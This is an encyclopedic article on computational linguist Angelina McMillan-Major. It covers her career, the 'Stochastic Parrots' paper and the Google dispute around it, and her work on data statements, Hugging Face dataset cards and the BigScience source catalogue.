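# Angelina McMillan-Major: career and work on language dataset documentation

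## Education, posts and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Angelina McMillan-Major is a computational linguist who studies how to document language data, recording where a collection of text, speech or signing comes from, whose language it contains and on what terms others may use it. She received her doctorate from the University of Washington in 2023, supervised by the linguist Emily M. Bender. Outside her field, she is best known as one of four people listed as authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The 2021 paper, about the risks of ever larger language models, set off a public dispute at Google.

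Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, speech recognisers and chatbots. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. A system's training data is the text, speech or signing it learns from.

In *What Does Consent Mean in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)?*, a 2024 interview from Society + Technology at UW, McMillan-Major explained the n-gram model, an older kind of language model that works from counts of short word sequences. If "the cat" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and "the cat meows" occurs 20 times, the model gives "meows" a probability of 20/1,000, or 2%, after "the cat". Longer sequences are rarer, so the model soon has too few counts to work from. Neural networks replace the counts with many numerical weights fitted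 to the data, and can give a sensible probability to a sequence that never occurred in it. Today's large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and they need billions of words of training data, which nobody can read back from the finished weights.

Dataset documentation describes what a dataset contains, how and why its makers built it, whom it represents and how others may use it. It is needed because a model's behaviour closely follows its data. In the interview, McMillan-Major gives the example of a model trained only on English, which is the wrong choice for another language. Most mismatches are harder to spot. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, a report by Chmielinski, Newman, McMillan-Major and colleagues, points out that a system developed in one country or professional domain may perform badly in another, and that users often cannot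 see the decisions responsible. Good documentation helps prospective users judge whether the data suits the job and gives auditors something to check. Writing it also makes creators examine their own choices, ideally while they can still change them, but they commonly write it after development has ended, when some of the information may already be lost.

The report's acronym stands for four requirements. Documentation must be comparable across datasets, legible to its audience, actionable, and robust, meaning that somebody keeps it up to date. Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be mandatory for anyone who creates, uses or sells a dataset or model, but they concede that it cannot secure accountability by itself and that no single format will fit every use.

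### Education and posts

McMillan-Major began her studies at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 2011, took an associate degree at Bellevue College in Washington State in 2013, and completed a BA in linguistics at the University of Washington in June 2015. These dates and those of her early posts come from her 2020 curriculum vitae. From September 2016 to June 2017 she was in the university's master's programme in computational linguistics, whose faculty director is Bender. Her courses that year included one on ethics in NLP, which covered privacy and the misrepresentation of demographic groups, and one in which she helped build a small grammar of Kazakh precise enough for a computer to apply.

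From 2015 to 2018, McMillan-Major was a contract development linguist for Appen, a company that supplies labelled data to technology firms. She worked on at least five annotation projects, which involve attaching labels to raw language, such as the part of speech of every word. Each project had its own datasets and instructions, so she had worked with dataset documentation from the annotator's side some years before she designed any.

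In the summers of 2015 to 2018 she also helped run the university's branch of STARTALK, a federally funded language programme, first as assistant director and in 2018 as director. The programme trained language teachers and taught science and technology in Russian to high-school students who had grown up with the language at home. In 2017 the organisers added Portuguese and Spanish. From June to August 2019 she was a research intern at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where she worked on neural methods for part-of-speech tagging that use linguistic knowledge.

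McMillan-Major's longest connection is with the University of Washington's Language Learning Center, which she joined as a graduate staff assistant in September 2017. The centre's staff make multimedia materials for language study and train instructors to do the same, according to its *About the LLC*. She gave technical support to the language departments, managed a media database and built online courses. Colleagues there were the first to encourage her to apply for the doctoral programme, she recalls in the acknowledgements to her dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (McMillan-Major, 2023), and the centre helped to pay for the degree.

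In 2020, McMillan-Major expected to finish her doctorate by June 2022. Bender's *Curriculum Vitae* gives the completion date as August 2023. Bender chaired the reading committee, whose other members were Batya Friedman, Gina-Anne Levow and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld. Friedman is the most relevant member to the content of the thesis because she developed value sensitive design, a method for bringing the values of affected people into the design of technology. Friedman and Bender had started the project on data statements, a form of documentation for language datasets, and McMillan-Major joined to help them organise a 2020 workshop, as she and Bender explain in their 2024 handbook, *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. During her doctorate, McMillan-Major also worked on dataset documentation with the company Hugging Face.

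As of 2024 she was a computational linguist at the Language Learning Center, working on methods for documenting and reclaiming languages, especially endangered ones, according to the description published with her interview with Society + Technology at UW. The report by Chmielinski and colleagues lists her as an independent researcher, which suggests that she did some of her documentation work outside that job.

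### The 2020 paper on automatic glossing

Her first paper in a conference proceedings, "Automating Gloss Generation in Interlinear Glossed Text", was unrelated to data ethics. It appeared in 2020 in the proceedings of the Society for Computation in Linguistics, two years after she presented an earlier stage of the work as a poster. It is the only single-author paper on her page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research (*Angelina McMillan-Major*).

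Interlinear glossed text is the format in which linguists present examples from a language that their readers may not know. The top line gives the original, cut into its meaningful parts. Below it stands a line of labels, the glosses, one for each part, and below that a translation. A Turkish sentence looks like this:

```
çocuk-lar    ev-de        uyu-yor
child-PL     house-LOC    sleep-PROG
'The children are sleeping at home.'
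```

PL marks the plural, LOC the locative case (being in or at a place) and PROG an action in progress. The middle line takes the most labour because the linguist has to analyse every part of every word. McMillan-Major set out to generate this line by machine. Her system used conditional random fields, a statistical method that labels a whole sequence together, so that each part's label can depend on the labels of its neighbours.

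That kind of context is needed because one form can have several meanings. Turkish *ev-i* can mean either "the house" as the object of a verb or "his or her house". The ending *-i* needs a different gloss in each case, so a program that looked up each part in a list would have to guess which gloss to use.

Such a tool is most useful for languages with few speakers and few resources, where glossed examples may be a large share of all the analysed material. Bender's own research created a demand for it. From 2012 she and Fei Xia led a pilot project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, to generate computer grammars for endangered languages from glosses and general facts about how languages vary. Grammars built this way reflect whatever is in the glosses, including the habits of the linguist who wrote them. In 2017, Kristen Howell, Bender and colleagues published a paper addressing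 inconsistent glossing.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

Bender described how the paper began in a 2021 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, *Emily M. Bender*. Timnit Gebru, who worked with Margaret Mitchell on ethical AI at Google, had noticed a push there towards ever larger language models. She messaged Bender on Twitter to ask whether any paper set out the possible downsides. Bender knew of none, but listed five or six worries off the top of her head, and about a day later said that the list looked like the outline of a paper.

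That was in early September 2020, and the deadline for the conference they chose was around 8 October. To meet it, Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of their team, and Bender brought in McMillan-Major, then her doctoral student. The seven pooled what they had read and wrote in a shared online document, without ever meeting as a whole group.

Google's internal reviewers approved the paper, but in late November the company told its employees who had co-written it to retract it or remove their names, and gave no reason. Gebru objected and lost her job. Google said she resigned, while her team said she was fired. Google fired Mitchell a few months later. The paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and names four authors, though seven people worked on it. Bender, who knows of events inside Google only second-hand, recalls that she and McMillan-Major let their Google colleagues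 decide whether to publish, and that those colleagues at first asked the two of them to publish it without them.

The content of "Stochastic Parrots" hardly explains the uproar over it. The paper is a survey with no experiments or new data analysis, and Lukas Biewald, who interviewed Bender for Gradient Dissent, found it fairly uncontroversial. Google publicly complained that it left out work on reducing the problems it described. Bender answers that nobody ever told her and her co-authors which work they had missed, and that they do cite some. They had expected trouble from OpenAI, whose model GPT-3 was their running example. By the time of the interview, people had downloaded the paper more than 10,000 times through a single link, far more than anything else she had written. She attributed much of that to Google's handling of the paper, so its fame is poor evidence for or against its arguments.

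"Stochastic Parrots" argues, among other things, that large language models cause environmental harm. The paper cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues (2019) that one exceptionally compute-intensive procedure, an automated search for a better network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated in 2021 that the search had emitted about 88 times less. The correction does not affect the paper's point that people in places such as the Maldives and Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate, while developers built their largest models for English. When McMillan-Major summarises the paper in her dissertation, she picks out this environmental burden on communities whose languages the technology mostly does not support.

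Money also affects who can do the research. Bender argued in the interview that if success always requires a bigger model, research groups and smaller companies without large amounts of data drop out, and so do language communities that cannot produce that much text. The field then loses whatever those people would have tried instead.

"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the size of a dataset taken from the internet does not guarantee its diversity, since some people write far more of the internet than others. OpenAI had assembled the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages to which Reddit users had linked, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men.

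Bender illustrates the possible consequences with a system Elia Robyn Speer built to predict a restaurant's star rating from the text of its reviews. The system learned partly from the reviews, but its general knowledge of words came from a large body of ordinary web text, where it learned each word from the words around it. It kept predicting too few stars for Mexican restaurants. The web text included hostile discussion of immigration from and through Mexico, so the system associated "Mexican" with unpleasant words, and the reviewers' opinions of the food could not fully outweigh that association. An honest description of the web text might have warned a developer about this problem, which the restaurant data would not have revealed.

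The authors coined the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which nobody can give such a description. A team incurs this debt when it collects a dataset without documenting it and lets it grow until documenting it afterwards is no longer feasible. The authors recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget could cover. Developers of the largest models did not follow this advice. Doing so would have slowed their progress considerably, since much of the progress after 2021 came from training on more data. Chmielinski and colleagues found that the training sets of most large language models were poorly documented, if they were documented at all, which supports the authors' diagnosis.

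Even full documentation of the data would solve only part of the problem. Bender insists that models add biases of their own, through what their designers choose to optimise and through commercial incentives. She points to model cards, a format that Mitchell, Gebru and others had developed at Google, as a way to tell users what they need to know about the model as well.

The paper's title comes from its most disputed argument. On this view, a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how such sequences combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean, like a parrot governed by chance ("stochastic" means random). The danger is that readers, who are used to fluent language coming from someone who means something by it, supply the meaning themselves.

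The reasoning behind this is in an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system exposed only to the language cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

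Current systems answer that question easily. In 2026 AI systems have proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best objection to the parrot argument is that a new proof is not in the training data, so a program that only recombined familiar strings ought not to find one. It seems more likely that the model has formed some internal representation of the things the text is about. Developers now also reward models for code that runs and for correct answers, and many models learn from images as well as text, so an octopus with nothing but a cable no longer describes their situation well.

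Bender has responded by distinguishing performance from understanding. She complained that people would not settle for saying GPT-3 produced coherent text, and had to add that it was understanding language, "which it absolutely isn't". She has maintained this view since, including in *The AI Con* (2025), a book written with Alex Hanna. Both positions appear in a 2025 discussion article by Marcel Binz and colleagues, "How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?" Eric Schulz and his co-authors argue that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. Bender and her co-authors argue that scientists often misuse and overrate these models, and would do better with specialised, interpretable tools.

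Whether a model grasps meaning depends largely on how meaning is defined. If meaning requires a speaker's intention, no benchmark will settle the question, because success at a task cannot by itself show that a model grasps meaning. But the octopus story was also a forecast of where such systems would fail, and that forecast was wrong. The claim about readers does not depend on the octopus story. As McMillan-Major notes in her dissertation, people tend to attribute meaning to fluent language even when they know that a machine produced it. A more capable model arguably makes this worse, since its wrong answers read just like its right ones.

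In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The four listed authors replied in a joint statement that the harms were already occurring and came from the actions of people and companies. They said regulators should make those companies document and disclose their training data.

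## Data statements for language datasets

Much of McMillan-Major's work builds on the data statement. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman defined it as "a characterization of a dataset" that gives developers and users the context to understand how far experimental results might generalise, how to deploy software appropriately, and what biases systems built on the dataset might reflect. They wanted a data statement in every paper that presents or uses a language dataset, and in the documentation of every finished system. Surveys of papers from two NLP conferences, in 2009 and 2015, had found that between 33% and 81% did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

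Data statements mainly address prejudice already present in the data, as in the Mexican restaurant case, and what Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called emergent bias in 1996. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for. Bender and Friedman illustrate it with an invented case in which a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts a program that a hospital in the American Midwest developed to detect disease outbreaks from local tweets. One component, meant to discard tweets that are not in English, learned English from edited American and British text, so it discards most of the relevant tweets from Abuja. Anyone in Abuja who read a data statement for that component would have seen the mismatch before installation.

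### The nine elements of Version 1

A data statement follows a schema, a fixed list of headings called elements. Version 1 had nine.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the makers included, and why |
| Language variety | A standard code such as en-US, and a description in prose |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people whose language the dataset contains; their number; any disordered speech |
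| Annotator demographic | Similar details, plus relevant training, for the people who labelled the data or wrote the labelling instructions |
| Speech situation | Time, place and intended audience; whether the language is spoken, signed or written, spontaneous or edited |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions that affected audio or video |
| Other | Anything else of relevance |
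| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any older datasets that went into this one |

The short form is a summary of 60 to 100 words with a pointer to the full statement, for papers that use a dataset someone has already documented. Bender and Friedman estimated that the long form takes two to three hours to write once the information is at hand. They based this estimate on two statements they prepared themselves, one for a collection of interviews that Friedman had helped to make. Gathering the information can take much longer.

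Other research groups were proposing their own forms of documentation at about the same time. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) point out in *Data Statements* that each group borrowed from an existing kind of document. Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Gebru and colleagues, imitate the specification sheets for electronic components. They describe any kind of dataset in detail, for expert readers. Dataset nutrition labels imitate food labels and give a brief overview that non-experts can also use. Model cards describe a trained model, including its intended uses and how its performance varies, and complement a datasheet. Data statements are modelled on the descriptions of participants in medical and social research, so they concentrate on the people who produced and labelled the language. Their intended readers include researchers, regulators, software buyers and advocates for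 affected communities.

### From Version 1 to Version 2

McMillan-Major and Bender recount that the project began in 2017 with a conversation over coffee, after Friedman gave a guest lecture on value sensitive design in Bender's graduate seminar. The seminar was probably the ethics course McMillan-Major took that academic year. Bender and Friedman thank her, among others, for discussion and comments on the 2018 paper.

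In value sensitive design, designers alternate between conceptual, technical and empirical work. They consider whom a technology affects, including people who never use it, build something, and study how people use it. Bender and Friedman had done the conceptual work and written two trial statements, but they had not watched anyone else write one. They had also imagined how data statements could go wrong. In one scenario, the field's main professional association makes them compulsory in a strict format in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls, because the association rejects many before review for missing or inadequate statements. Some researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. To avoid that outcome, Bender and Friedman wanted a wide range of practitioners to try the schema before anyone standardised it.

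That trial was the workshop McMillan-Major helped to organise, planned for the 2020 Language Resources and Evaluation Conference. After the conference was cancelled because of the pandemic, the workshop moved to Zoom and ran for two hours a day from 11 to 13 May. It drew 38 practitioners from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets. Just over half of the datasets contained varieties of English, and the others included Basque, Javanese and Yoruba. The material ranged from tweets to proverbs.

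Participants worked in small groups. One person used the elements as questions about a dataset, while somebody who knew the data answered and drafted the text. They started on four elements the first day and five the second, finished the drafts as homework, and reviewed each other's work. On the last day they discussed what to change. McMillan-Major and her co-authors then analysed the drafts, the participants' notes, and recordings of the group discussions.

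The drafts exposed problems the schema's designers had missed. Because the curation rationale came first, people filled it with general introductions to their data. The schema suited translation datasets badly, since their makers had two or more languages to describe. Under "recording quality", which Bender and Friedman had intended for audio and video, participants reported errors from scanning printed text, unreliable access to online platforms and dead links. Participants also asked for places to describe preprocessing (changes to the raw data, such as standardising spelling), limitations, metadata and ethical review, and for a glossary.

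Version 2 added those five elements, plus a header and an executive summary for the introductory material. It also merged speech situation with text characteristics and widened recording quality into "capture quality". These changes raised the number of elements from nine to fifteen.

The team then compared this draft with datasheets, an already widespread format from researchers at a large technology company. They matched each datasheet question to an element where they could. If no element fitted, they either found a place for the information or ruled it out of scope, for example because it did not concern language. After the comparison, they changed the instructions for five elements (header, curation rationale, source datasets, preprocessing and metadata) but added no new ones. This suggests the workshop had revealed most of the large gaps, though the team decided what counted as out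 of scope.

Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) published the result in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, with 16 general recommendations and 47 for particular elements. One recommendation, taken from the workshop's method, is that dataset developers have an outsider interview them about their dataset. Another suggests a sentence that researchers at institutions without an ethics board can use to say that no review was available, so that they are not shut out. The guide also defines its key terms. The authors had needed these definitions themselves, because the two linguists and Friedman, a designer, often misunderstood one another.

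The 2024 article about this process appeared in the first issue of the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*, and its three authors contributed equally. They acknowledge that the process mostly involved people who create datasets. The workshop participants were all language technologists except for one legal scholar, so the workshop was a better test of whether people can write data statements than of whether a hospital buyer or a community advocate can use them.

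### An example from German Sign Language

One of the workshop drafts became the published statement for the Public DGS Corpus, a collection of German Sign Language (DGS) at the University of Hamburg. In *Data Statement for the Public DGS Corpus* (2020), Schulder, Blanck and colleagues describe 50 hours of video, mostly of pairs of deaf people in conversation, with German and English translations. They have since updated the statement for Versions 2 and 3 of the schema.

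According to the annotator demographic and limitations sections, the English was translated from the German, not from the signing. Professional translators produced the German and kept it close to what people signed. Staff, mostly students, then translated it into freer, more concise English, and a few of them did not know DGS. A developer who missed this might use the English to score a program that translates DGS into English, and the program could then score lower for correctly including details that the English left out.

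The limitations element also covers the corpus's pose data, which are computer estimates of where each signer's joints are in every frame. The estimates are two-dimensional, so they lack the depth needed to animate a three-dimensional signing figure. Scripts removed some errors, but nobody corrected the data by hand, so the positions are not verified measurements.

The description of the signing situation also helps readers avoid overestimating what a program can recognise. The project kept hearing people out of the studio, because signers might have adjusted their language for them, and it paired participants of similar age and background where possible. The conversations are mainly informal, and everyone in them uses DGS as their main language. A program that recognises this signing well may still fail on a formal speech or a hearing beginner, and its accuracy score alone would not show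 this.

Version 2 of the schema defined "speaker" to include people who sign, but the Hamburg team evidently still found the word awkward. In their 2021 update, Schulder and colleagues changed "speaker demographic" to "participant demographic" and replaced "speech" with "language production".

### Unknown speakers and small communities

Many datasets contain text by people who cannot be asked about their age or background. One of the trial statements from 2018 covers about 19,000 tweets from more than 1,500 accounts, which Zeerak Waseem (now Zeerak Talat) and Dirk Hovy had collected to study hate speech. The statement contains no direct information about the writers' gender or social class. Its estimate, based partly on studies of who uses Twitter and partly on the curators' impressions, is that the writers include both younger and older adults and that most are probably white.

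Bender and colleagues advise writers who lack some details about a dataset to say which ones are missing and document the rest. They recommend basing estimates on studies of the larger population the speakers belong to, and advise against using software that guesses details, such as a person's gender from their name. They also advise writers to distinguish estimates from details the speakers provided.

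This is honest, but the estimates may be of little use. Waseem and Hovy searched for contentious words and added the timelines of some prolific users, so the average Twitter user is a poor guide to who wrote these tweets. The other elements are more informative. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian cooking programme, which was also a main topic of the sexist tweets. The racist tweets were mostly about Islam. Even without knowing anything about the writers, a developer can see that a filter trained on this data may miss other kinds of abuse.

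Machine-generated text raises the same problem indirectly. The guide recommends describing the people whose language was used to train the generating system, if that information is available, which it rarely is for today's large language models.

In a small community, demographic details can reveal who someone is. If a language has a dozen speakers, "a male teacher in his seventies" may be enough to identify one of them. Bender and colleagues recommend giving ranges instead of exact values and describing the dataset as a whole without attaching details to individuals. They also suggest keeping sensitive information out of the statement so that the statement can be public even when the data is not. Bender and Friedman noted in 2018 that researchers can ask speakers and annotators for permission to publish such details.

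The Hamburg project follows this advice only in part. It asked participants about their occupation, schooling, family and degree of deafness, but it publishes only gender, age group and region, which it links to individual participants. Two genders, four age groups and 13 regions give 104 possible combinations for 330 participants, an average of about three people per combination. The participants are also visible on video, so anyone who knows them can recognise them. Withholding the other answers protects those details but does not conceal who took part, so the project relies on consent for that. Participants received copies of their recordings and could exclude any passage from publication, and three of the 330 did not allow any public release.

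Ranges also make a statement less useful. The description of the speakers is there mainly to help readers tell whether the data suits a given group of users, and a vaguer description makes that harder. The guide leaves the balance to each project.

### How widely researchers document such details

In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) examined 4,041 articles describing datasets in two scientific journals between 2015 and mid-2023. About 5% of the articles concerned language data, and roughly 18% of those described the speech context, such as the dialect or whether the language was spoken or written. They also checked 232 papers from a track for datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2021 to 2023, where the share was 72%.

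The NeurIPS track recommended that authors attach a datasheet, data statement or nutrition label, and 91% of the papers came with such documentation. The journals' guidelines did not request these details so explicitly. Prompting authors therefore seems to work, although machine learning researchers may already have been more familiar with such documentation. The figures do not count data statements specifically. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues recorded whether information was present, even if it was incomplete, so a paper that mentioned a dialect in passing would qualify.

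They used a language model to extract the details from the papers' ordinary prose. Some workshop participants had wanted data statements that software could process or even write. McMillan-Major and colleagues decided against this, arguing that a format designed for machines would be harder for people to read, and that writing a statement by hand makes dataset creators think about their data. Language models have weakened the first reason, since they can analyse text written for people. The second still applies, because a creator who has a model write the statement may never notice the gaps in the data.

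Prompting has done little to increase reporting of annotator demographics. Only 3.6% of the journal articles that involved annotation described the annotators, compared with 2.2% at NeurIPS, though the journhals' rate rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2023. In their 2023 conference talk *Data Statements*, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, who designed the schema, suggested that its annotator demographic element should probably also cover how a project selected its annotators and the conditions in which they worked.

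## Dataset cards and the BigScience catalogue

Data statements depended on researchers who were willing to write them. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing datasets and models, could show a template to everyone who uploaded a dataset. McMillan-Major worked there as an intern, according to the acknowledgements in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Language Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, De Toni and colleagues, 2024). Her 2020 curriculum vitae does not list the internship. Her papers from 2021 to 2023 list both Hugging Face and the University of Washington as her affiliations, while the 2024 article lists only the university. None of these sources gives a start or end date for the internship, and since papers often appear long after the work, she may have left well before 2023.

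Her main collaborator at Hugging Face was Yacine Jernite, who coordinated data work in the BigScience project and now heads the company's Machine Learning and Society team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite*. Jernite co-wrote every paper on her ACL Anthology page, *Angelina McMillan-Major*, except the one on glossing.

### The dataset card

A dataset card is the page visitors see when they open a dataset on Hugging Face. It is a text file stored with the data, and its author can add labels for the licence, language and other basic facts, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*. McMillan-Major was the lead author, with Osei and colleagues, of the paper about the card's template, *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). The paper calls the card a "data card".

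McMillan-Major and her colleagues began by listing everyone with a stake in the documentation, a step taken from value sensitive design. Hugging Face sets the standard, the people who add a dataset write its card, and prospective users read the card to decide whether the data suits them. Indirect stakeholders may never handle the data but are affected by its use, and they include the people whose language it contains. The team gave them high priority because the way people speak or write can reveal where they come from and which social groups they belong to. Indirect stakeholders may not know the field's jargon, so the cards had to be clear and easy to navigate.

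The authors also saw every dataset as the result of someone's choices, which its card should state and explain. This can be difficult on Hugging Face, because the person who adds a dataset may not have made it.

The first template had eight sections. McMillan-Major and her co-authors tried it on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. They asked SNLI's makers and the Hugging Face team for comments, then reorganised the template into five sections.

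| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, links and a contact; the tasks the data suits; its languages |
| Dataset structure | An example, the data fields, and the division into training and test portions |
| Dataset creation | Why the curators made it; where the language came from and who produced it; who annotated it and how; personal information |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases and other limitations |
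| Additional information | Curators, licence, citation and contributors |

The section on dataset creation changed most. It now opens with the curation rationale, so that readers know the curators' goals before judging their methods. The heading for personal information and the request to consider social impact, both good and bad, were new.

Authors cannot easily revise a published paper when a dataset changes or somebody finds a fault in it. The team therefore kept the cards on GitHub, where other people could correct them. They also put "More Information Needed" under the headings to encourage authors and visitors to fill the gaps.

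A card contains more of what a programmer needs to load a dataset than a data statement does, and less about the people behind the data. It has one open question about who produced the language instead of the data statement's detailed list of speaker characteristics. The paper's sample card is for ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from three Reddit forums. It describes the language as English "as spoken by users of the target subreddits". A data statement would call for the variety of English and at least an estimate of who those users were.

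The cards were part of Datasets, a software library that lets programmers load different datasets with the same commands. McMillan-Major was one of more than 30 authors on the 2021 paper about the library, which by then included over 650 datasets.

She was also one of dozens of authors on the papers about GEM (2021), a benchmark for systems that generate text, and its successor GEMv2 (2022), which covers 40 documented datasets in 51 languages. None of GEM's original datasets had a card, so McMillan-Major and colleagues adapted the template and wrote one for each. They added a heading for the impact on underserved communities. For example, a dataset in a language with few resources might record only some university students taking part in an experiment. If developers have no other data, people could mistake a model trained on it for a model of the whole language.

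### How completely people fill in the cards

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed the 7,433 cards they found among about 24,000 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had content in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data had the least content, although it is probably the one that matters most to indirect stakeholders.

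The site has since grown more than twentyfold. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets, of which 10.2% had a language label and 12.9% a label for the intended task. These low percentages do not measure how complete the cards are, because many of the datasets contain no language and an author can name the language in the card's text without adding the label.

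*No Language Data Left Behind* (2025) found that 18.4% of cards for English datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.7% for Chinese, 2.5% for Korean and 1.6% for Japanese. These figures may overstate how many cards are complete, since a heading can be present with only the placeholder beneath it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets connected to published models and apps and found that 34.7% had no card file.

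*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared a small selection of datasets from several repositories. Those from Hugging Face had the most complete documentation on average, but very few from any site scored above 50%. A template and a prominent place to put it seem to help somewhat, but they do not ensure that people write documentation. Datasets in the NeurIPS dataset track, which explicitly recommended documentation, were much better documented.

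Judging a model also requires knowing which datasets it was trained on. Of the 1.9 million models in the *Permissive-Washing* audit, only 7.1% had their training datasets listed in their metadata, so for most models the dataset cards would be hard to find, however good they were.

McMillan-Major worked on two other ways to show people what a dataset contains. "Measuring Data" (2022), by Margaret Mitchell and nine co-authors including McMillan-Major, proposes describing datasets with standard measurements so that they can be compared, as objects can be by height and width. Software can calculate many of these measurements without anyone writing a card. In the same year, McMillan-Major, Amandalynne Paullada and Jernite led a project to build an interactive tool for exploring English datasets and models for detecting hate speech. They intended it partly for online communities that want to challenge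 how platforms moderate them. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *Angie McMillan-Major* page showed a runtime error for the tool.

### The BigScience catalogue

Dataset cards usually describe data that already exists. BigScience gave McMillan-Major a chance to describe possible sources on a large scale before anyone collected them. This open research workshop, started by Hugging Face and two French computing bodies, drew more than a thousand participants from May 2021. Its main goal was to train and publicly release a multilingual language model about the size of GPT-3.

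McMillan-Major was the lead author of both accounts of the resulting catalogue, the 2024 article and an earlier preprint. The organisers chose 13 target groups based on the languages BigScience members knew: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Indic languages, Indonesian, Niger-Congo languages (a large African family), Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese and programming languages. For each human language, they wanted material from the different regions where people speak it.

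They first asked BigScience's working groups what they needed to know about a source. The groups named almost 40 kinds of metadata, which were then grouped, ranked and turned into an online form in English, with multiple-choice questions where possible. They decided against existing metadata standards because these might put off volunteers who did not know them.

They then tested the form on the French newspaper *Le Monde* and its publisher. Some questions, especially those about data processing, turned out not to suit every kind of source, so the organisers defined three types with different questions:

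- a primary source, such as a newspaper, radio station or book collection;
- a processed language dataset, which somebody has already prepared for NLP;
- a language organisation or advocate, meaning an organisation or person that holds or manages language sources.

For every entry, volunteers recorded the languages, where the people who produced the material lived, and how to contact the person or organisation that owned or managed it. For primary sources and datasets, they also recorded the format, size and licence. If the licence was unclear, they gave their best judgement on whether developers could train a model on the material while respecting the wishes of the people involved.

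The entries came from six online hackathons between October and December 2021, each lasting one to six hours. BigScience ran one on African languages with the research community Masakhane, one on Asian languages with Machine Learning Tokyo, and one on Latin American Spanish with LatinX in AI. The other three covered Basque, English in the Americas and Europe, and English in the Indo-Pacific. Participants looked for suitable sources and filled in the form, but did not collect the text itself.

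Forty-one people submitted entries to the catalogue, fewer than the organisers wanted. Judging by the 11 who answered a survey, most contributors already belonged to BigScience or one of its partners. Six of the 11 had submitted only sources in languages they knew well. Three had submitted sources in almost all the target languages, most of which they did not know.

The hackathons produced 192 entries: 98 primary sources, 64 datasets and 30 organisations. English appears in 60 entries and Spanish in 36, but Chinese in only 20, fewer than Vietnamese or French. McMillan-Major and colleagues write that English and Spanish make up about half of the target languages recorded, but this seems to be a share of entries, many of which list several languages. The two account for about 28% of all the target-language labels in the paper's table, which is still a clear skew.

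The number of languages is less certain. The preprint *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) reports 432 different language tags, while the 2024 article reports 955 for the same 192 entries. Both report that 380 languages appear in only one or two entries. The lower total fits this better because it leaves about 50 languages with more entries, roughly the number BigScience eventually used.

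Licence information was missing from 71 entries, or 37%. The licence questions did not apply to organisations, so this figure somewhat overstates the problem. If all 30 organisations are among the 71, about a quarter of the data sources lacked the information. That is still a serious gap in a catalogue meant to establish what developers may use. Respondents confirmed that primary sources often have no stated licence.

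Volunteers also struggled to say whether a source contained personal information, such as names, health details or political opinions. Only 13% of entries recorded none, and about a third were unclear or blank. The organisers eventually dropped the question and advised treating every source as if it contained some. This was cautious, but it meant that the software that later processed the text had to find the personal details.

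### From the catalogue to ROOTS and BLOOM

BigScience used the catalogue to help build ROOTS, its training corpus. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) describe the corpus as 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By then the catalogue had grown to 252 entries.

About 62% of ROOTS, measured in bytes, came from sources that participants selected and documented. The catalogue supplied only part of this, and Laurençon and colleagues do not report its share. Participants also proposed 456 more websites, added code from GitHub and Stack Exchange, and drew on Masader, a list of Arabic datasets. Code makes up roughly 11% of the corpus, so documented sources in human languages make up about half.

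The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of text from a general web crawl. BigScience added it partly because the selected sources fell about a third short of the amount of data that would make the best use of the available computing time. It also wanted BLOOM to be easier to compare with earlier large models, which had relied heavily on web crawls.

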